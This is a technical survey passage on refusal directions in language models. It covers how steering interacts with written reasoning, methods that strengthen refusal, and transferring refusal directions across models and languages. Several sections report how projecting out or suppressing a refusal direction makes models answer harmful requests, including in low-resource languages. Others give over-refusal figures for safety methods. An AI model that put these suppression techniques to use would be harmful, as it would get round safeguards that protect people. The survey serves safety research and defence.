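Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model without written reasoning has to settle whether to refuse by the first token of its reply, so a developer can steer the activations just before that point. A reasoning model draws on its written reasoning, through attention, while it writes the answer. If that reasoning includes the conclusion that the request is harmful, the model can still refuse after steering has changed the activations. Steering can also change the reasoning itself, which can then change the answer.

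### Whether the direction still controls refusal

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek's much larger R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means direction. In some runs they kept the model's original reasoning, in some they removed it, and in others they had the model write new reasoning under steering.

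Suppose the prompt contributes 5 towards refusal, the original reasoning adds 3, and steering subtracts 3, for a total of 5. If the model writes its reasoning under steering, that reasoning leans towards answering and contributes −2 instead of 3, so the total falls to 0. The model should answer more requests when the total is lower.

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered | Total in the example |
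| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Original | 0% | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Yes | Original | 39% to 43% | 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48% | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Yes | None | 70% | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% | 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 |

The second row gives the best results for two directions, one measured at the end of the prompt (39%) and one at the end of the reasoning (43%). Steering overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept, and nearly all of them when the model could also rewrite its reasoning. The direction therefore still affects refusals in this model, but much of its effect comes through changes to the written reasoning.

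The figure of 70% is harder to interpret. The model had refused all 100 requests, so any disturbance could only increase the number answered. Yang and colleagues do not report a run with neither steering nor reasoning, which would show how much of the increase came from deleting the reasoning alone. They also tested only one model and only steered it away from refusal, so the results do not show how well adding the direction would cause refusals.

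In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that projecting out a refusal direction reduced refusals in four open reasoning models, but less reliably than in models without written reasoning. Scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found average losses of under 1% on general tests of ordinary chat models.

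### Where in the reasoning the outcome is settled

To measure how much the reasoning matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the four models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five reasoning passages per prompt and five answers per passage, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If every answer after one passage scored 0 and every answer after another scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two passages and zero within each.

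Holding the passage fixed greatly reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

The researchers then had two of the models continue from different points in the reasoning on 32 prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the passage. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. The same sentences had similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained that model to reason about written safety rules, but it is also larger than the Llama model, which could explain the difference instead. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model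 Knows* (2026) likewise found that arguments could turn GPT-OSS's refusals into answers, or make it refuse harmless requests.

Other evidence suggests that whether a model will refuse is often predictable before it begins reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activation at the first reasoning token in four open models. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the token itself was little help in predicting this. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations usually led to the same outcome.

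Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that reasoning changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in two Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

These findings are compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results. A probe can predict an outcome that the reasoning could still change, and many prompts are so clearly harmful or harmless that every passage leads to the same result. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately left such prompts out of their sentence-by-sentence test. Both studies suggest that steering at the end of the prompt or in the first few sentences should work better than steering later.

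Some poorly aligned models are an exception. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal probe's score as models reasoned about harmful prompts. In the poorly aligned models, the score stayed high until the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply. The score dropped little or not at all in better-aligned models, including versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4.

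The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Switching off about 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in the distilled Llama model and from 31% to 3% in a distilled Qwen model. MMLU-Pro scores fell by no more than one point.

Yin and colleagues describe the probe's high score as an intention to refuse. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the score may partly measure whether the model detects harm. A model could keep detecting harm throughout its reasoning without being about to refuse.

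Cutting the reasoning short made these models refuse more often, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiment the original reasoning helped maintain refusals. The results probably differ because of the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model's reasoning had led it to refuse, while Yin and colleagues also included requests that the model went on to answer.

### Steering reasoning models towards refusal

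García-Ferrero and colleagues steered a reasoning model, Qwen3-Next-80B, away from political refusals, but other researchers have steered reasoning models the opposite way, to make them safer.

*TrustMI* (2026) steers how far a model trusts its user, and applies the steering vector only while the model reads the user's message. In Qwen3.5-9B, this still changed refusals of harmful tasks, even though the model reasoned without steering before it answered. Steering towards distrust lowered scores on harmless tasks by 5.0 points with reasoning on, compared with 14.6 when the model answered directly.

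Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, combine a prompt with a steering vector. They add reminders to be responsible before and after the user's request, and compute the vector from the effect of those reminders on harmful prompts:

v = (mean activation with the reminders) − (mean activation without them)

Adding v while the reminders are present strengthens their effect. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including a test of AlphaSteer. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests. The XSTest column gives F1 scores, where higher is better.

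| Method | Attack success on HarmBench | Attack success on WildJailbreak | XSTest | MATH500 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% | 40.3% | 0.831 | 92.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 36.3% | 44.6% | 0.845 | 65.8% |
| Reminders only | 10.5% | 10.4% | 0.926 | 91.0% |
| Reminders and vector | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.920 | 90.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the reminders. Adding the vector helped further, with almost no downside in this model, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's XSTest score from 0.925 to 0.893.

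AlphaSteer gave no protection here and greatly reduced accuracy in maths, although in its developers' tests on models without written reasoning, maths scores changed by no more than three points. AlphaSteer's matrix leaves an activation unchanged only if that activation resembles the harmless ones used to fit the matrix. If steering stays on during the reasoning, a long passage may contain many activations unlike those, and small changes to them could add up. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and different settings might have worked better.

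A third method uses a separate direction for each of twenty safety principles, such as privacy or child safety. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, compute each direction v_k from the average activation on unsafe examples, u_k, to the average on safe ones, s_k. They add it only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average by more than a margin δ:

h′ = h + α × (the sum of v_k over all principles with |h − s_k| − |h − u_k| > δ)

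For example, if an activation is 4 away from the safe average and 1 away from the unsafe average, the difference is 3, so the method adds the direction if δ is below 3.

On 2,000 held-out prompts, this reduced the number of unsafe reasoning passages in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 354 to 197, and unsafe answers from 360 to 203. The model kept 97.7% of its average score on three ability tests. In MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, unsafe reasoning fell by 77% but unsafe answers by only 24%, so making the reasoning safer does not always make the answer equally safe. A model can also set out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse, and counting refusals in the final answers would miss those details.

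Steering the model once, while it processed the prompt, worked better than continuing to steer it as it began to respond. Continued steering made a 1.5-billion-parameter model less safe and sometimes caused the 7-billion-parameter model to produce broken text. The main results do not include over-refusal, so some of the improvement may have come from refusing harmless requests.

### Changing the reasoning text instead

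A developer can also steer a model by adding text to its reasoning instead of changing its activations. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a separate safety model to score each step of the reasoning. If the score is too low, their method inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue.

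The method was tested on six models that take images as well as text. In one, the success rate of a set of image-based attacks fell from 69% to 6%. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough, which fits the evidence that the outcome forms early. Like TERM, the method doesn't store a direction, but its phrase and safety threshold might still need changing after a model update.

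Ri and colleagues found that similar methods often increase over-refusal. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, a method that inserts safety reminders reduced compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 33% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 45%. They did not test Ghosal and colleagues' method.

Training can make safer reasoning permanent. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell a model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then fine-tune the model on the reasoning and refusals it writes in response. They call the instruction "refusal steering", but it does not alter activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 53% to 29%, while refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. Training the model to refuse without reasoning raised refusals of the safe prompts to 62%.

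Ri and colleagues found much less favourable results for ThinkSafe. It reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%. The model was larger and the harmless prompts came from different sources, so a good XSTest score may not carry over to other harmless requests. More training data may help. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), over-refusal after another kind of safety training became almost negligible when the training set grew from 500 to 3,000 examples.

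### Methods tied to the start of a reply

Several methods from earlier sections depend on the point where a reply begins. No one appears to have tested what happens to each of them when an update adds written reasoning, so the following are inferences from how the methods work.

Developers would need to change how they usually choose a refusal vector. Arditi and colleagues, and later Cheng and colleagues, scored candidate vectors by the probability that the next token would begin a refusal. In a reasoning model, the next token begins the reasoning, whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so developers would have to judge complete answers instead. Searching those answers for stock refusal phrases would not be enough. In a hand-labelled sample from Yang and colleagues' model, this method found only 36% of refusals.

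AlphaSteer's refusal vector comes from the last token of the prompt (Sheng et al.). A reasoning model's prompt also has a last token, and steering there can influence the reasoning that follows. But the vector would no longer act directly on the first words of the answer, so its strength might need adjusting.

Once its condition is met, CAST steers every token the model generates. If the model writes out its reasoning, that could mean thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred, and the results in *Chain of Risk* suggest that continued steering can damage the text. Steering only the prompt or the first few sentences might be safer. REINS already limits its boost to the first few tokens. In a reasoning model, those tokens would be part of the reasoning, which could be a good place for the boost.

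A refusal token can come before or after the model's reasoning, and both positions have drawbacks. If it comes before, its probability cannot reflect the reasoning, and the answer might contradict it. If it comes after, the reasoning will usually have settled whether the model refuses. Most refusal probabilities would then be close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would change few responses. A token that can appear partway through the reasoning, like the red flag token, would avoid the need to choose between the two positions.

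When testing an old vector on a reasoning model, a developer should let the model write new reasoning under steering. Reusing stored reasoning would save computation but could make the vector look much weaker than it is, as Yang and colleagues' experiment showed.

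## Moving a refusal direction to another model or language

When a developer replaces a model with one from another family, the old refusal vector does not fit the new model. The simplest remedy is to run the original prompts through the new model and compute the direction again. Transferring the old direction is mainly useful when the developer has the vector but not the prompts used to compute it. If the transfer works, it is also evidence that different models represent refusal in similar ways.

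### Why copying a vector fails

An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a developer can't add a vector from one model to an activation in the other. Having the same number of entries wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing in training makes a given position mean the same thing in two models. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. Adding the first model's vector to the second model's activations would move them at right angles to the second model's refusal direction.

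Real models behave much like this. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the source model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the target model's own. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a directly copied direction had no effect. Models built from the same base are an exception. The low-rank operation from the refusal-token work and the vectors swapped between safety-trained versions of Llama 2 both worked without conversion.

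### Learning a map from paired activations

To connect two models, researchers run the same prompts through both. Let each column of X_s hold the source model's activation for one prompt, and let the matching column of X_t hold the target model's. Least-squares fitting chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖WX_s − X_t‖² + β‖W‖²

The first term measures how far the mapped activations are from the real ones, and the second limits overfitting, as in AlphaSteer. The solution is

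W = X_t X_sᵀ (X_s X_sᵀ + βI)⁻¹

An affine map approximates the target activation h_t as Wh_s + b, where h_s is the source activation. If the refusal direction d is the difference between two mean activations, it maps to Wd, because b cancels in the subtraction. For example, if W turns (x, y) into (y, 2x), the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 1.2), which the developer can then scale to length one.

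A condition vector needs a different formula from a steering vector because it scores activations. A vector that does this moves through the transpose of the reverse map, from target to source (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). In the example, the reverse map turns (a, b) into (b/2, a), so the score 0.6x + 0.8y becomes 0.8a + 0.3b. The detection vector is therefore (0.8, 0.3), while the steering vector is (0.8, 1.2). A developer moving CAST to a new model would need a map in each direction.

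### Tests between model sizes and families

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ordinary text, with and without chat logs. They tested only the suppression of refusal. A vector mapped from either model to the other had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector.

However, each setting had only 15 samples, so one changed answer moves the result by almost 7 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also chose layers where steering already worked in both models, which a developer could do only after computing a refusal vector for the new model.

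Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had less success with affine maps in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team got mixed or negative results with these maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear network trained on the same data as the steering vectors. Later papers describe this method but do not specify whether it added refusal, suppressed it or did both.

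These methods match one source layer to one target layer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) matches each target layer to a mixture of source layers. For example, a target layer might correspond to 50% layer 10, 30% layer 11 and 20% layer 12, with proportions that depend on the prompt. A second map, shared by all layers, then converts the mixture to the target's activation space.

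Sudakov and colleagues trained these maps on about a thousand general conversations, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To steer a model that has no steering vector, the method maps the model's activations into the space of a model that has one, steers them there, and maps the resulting change back. They tested the method only for suppressing refusals. On all three sets of harmful requests, it was more effective than the other maps they tried. Limiting each layer to its single best counterpart made the mapped activations less accurate.

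Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. They use 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, as reference points. In each model, they measure the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation for every anchor, after subtracting the average anchor activation. This gives 300 numbers whatever the model's size. They average these numbers over several source models to get a list c, and then build a vector for the target:

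v = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀

Here a₁ to a₃₀₀ are the target's own anchor activations, centred in the same way and scaled to length one. Kim and Han steered Mistral 7B towards and away from refusal with a direction from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe.

| Test prompts | Direction | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength 5 |
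| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | Transferred | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| WildJailbreak | Mistral's own | 58% | 81% | 89% |
| WildJailbreak | Random | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| JailbreakBench | Transferred | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral's own | 10% | 33% | 54% |
| JailbreakBench | Random | 40% | 33% | 47% |
| XSTest | Transferred | 54% | 86% | 100% |
| XSTest | Mistral's own | 39% | 86% | 94% |
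| XSTest | Random | 86% | 86% | 88% |

Kim and Han report gains of 22, 43 and 46 points in the share of safe responses, but these are differences between steering strengths of −5 and 5. Compared with no steering, adding the transferred direction raised the share by 5, 32 and 14 points. On JailbreakBench, a random direction raised it by 14 points. Kim and Han call this share a refusal rate, but it includes harmless answers as well as refusals, and it can't be used to detect over-refusal.

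Gemma 2 9B fitted the pattern poorly. The refusal directions of the other four families, measured against the anchors, had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.94 with one another, but only 0.23 to 0.30 with Gemma's. Sudakov and colleagues' maps were also less accurate when one of the models was Gemma. Transfer to a model from a new family may therefore work much worse than the average result.

### Transferring a direction or rebuilding one

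A mapped vector can control refusal in the target even if the source's refusal direction contributed little. A least-squares map always outputs a weighted sum of the target's own activations. If researchers fit the map on harmful and harmless prompts, those activations differ largely along the target's refusal direction, so the output may point that way regardless of the input. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, random source directions had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping.

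The same worry applies to Kim and Han's method, since 80 of their 300 anchors are safety prompts. If the numbers in c are positive for harmful anchors and negative for the rest, v is close to a difference in means computed on the target itself. What comes from the source models would then be mostly labels for the anchors rather than a direction. That could still be useful to a developer who has no labelled prompts.

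*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* addresses the worry with a stricter map, R, that can only rotate:

minimise ‖RX_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_t X_sᵀ. (Strictly, the condition also allows reflections.) A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so directions that are perpendicular in the source stay perpendicular in the target. Unlike W, it cannot map more than one direction to the target's refusal direction. Its inverse is its transpose, so steering vectors and condition vectors transform in the same way.

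The researchers first had to scale each dimension of the activations to the same variance. This raised the cosine similarity between the mapped direction and Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction to 0.998, from 0.68 for the direction mapped from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral.

They then used the rotation to move refusal directions from transformers to models with other architectures. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention, and Zamba2 combines the two approaches. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers before and after the researchers projected out a direction.

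| Target model | Source model | Before | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

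In Falcon-Mamba, removing the mapped direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own direction (41.5%). The result for RWKV-6 is less clear because removing a random direction also had a large effect.

The study also tested adding refusal with the least-squares map. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the mapped direction reduced one attack's success rate from 97% to 28.5% with a direction from Llama and to 29.5% with one from Mistral. Adding mapped directions to the residual stream of transformers helped little.

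The rotation test only partly removes the worry. A rotation of 4,096 numbers still has more than eight million adjustable angles. The researchers fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts, so it could line up the main contrast in those prompts even if the two models shared little else. The random direction is also an easy control to beat, because the researchers removed its overlap with the target model's refusal direction before testing it.

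They also trained a harm detector on seven categories of prompt and tested it on an eighth. The mapped detector and the target model's own detector did worse on the same categories. They take this as evidence that the mapping doesn't rebuild the target's direction, but a rebuilt copy would also do worse on those categories.

Fitting the map on text unrelated to harm addresses the concern more directly, because such text isn't particularly likely to bias the map towards the refusal direction. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call tools, fits its maps on benign inputs alone. Bello and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues also used general text, so their results are better evidence that models share a refusal direction, though neither group tested adding the direction.

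A mapped direction might also help a developer who has few labelled prompts for the new model. With the same small number of labels from Falcon-Mamba, a direction mapped from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in a new category, while a direction computed only from those labels detected 62.8%. Both had a 5% false alarm rate, and neither was computed using prompts from that category. But the mapped direction also required many more labelled prompts in Llama, and a developer who has those prompts could usually run them through the new model instead.

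### Using one direction across languages

A model represents prompts in different languages in the same activation space, so a refusal direction found in one language can be used in another without mapping between spaces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages to test how well this works.

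Projecting out the English direction greatly increased harmful answers in every language. Projecting out directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well in the three models tested, which then answered nearly 90% or more of harmful requests in most languages. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai reduced that share to nearly zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced it only from 58% to 28%. These tests used only harmful prompts, so they did not measure how often the added directions made the models refuse harmless requests.

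Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, which explains the transfer. They attribute weaker safety outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but this can't be the whole explanation. On a measure of that separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

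In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text exists in each. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, but only 44% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. A direction computed from the ten well-covered languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85. However, harmful prompts in those languages scored lower along the direction, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses.

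Shire and Kim's probes had a similar problem after model updates. Aziz and colleagues therefore kept the direction and reset the threshold for each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their method adds the direction to prompts above the threshold and projects it out of the rest. On average across the three models and six languages, the models refused 67% of harmful prompts and 13% of harmless ones. With the same data, they refused 52% and 18% under CAST, and about 60% and 53% under AdaSteer.

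Resetting the threshold did not fix every failure. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. It had caught 68% of those that Qwen still answered, but adding the direction did not make Qwen refuse. Llama needed the examples from each language, because a threshold set only on the well-covered languages made it less selective than it was without steering.

The language used to compute the direction matters too. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered. A dash means no figure was reported.

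| Language of the requests | No steering | English direction added | English direction removed | Language's own direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.9% | – | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 97.7% | 72.2% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 99.1% | 92.0% |

The English direction worked at least partly in all four languages. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction did not increase harmful answers even in the language it came from. The model seldom refuses in these languages, so their prompts provide little information about refusal. Layer 30, where Ivanova measured the Bashkir direction, was also a poor fit, because that direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40.

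A developer adding a language to an existing model can start with a refusal direction from a language in which the model already refuses reliably. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to restore refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, but found that the transfer failed or had the opposite effect under some conditions.
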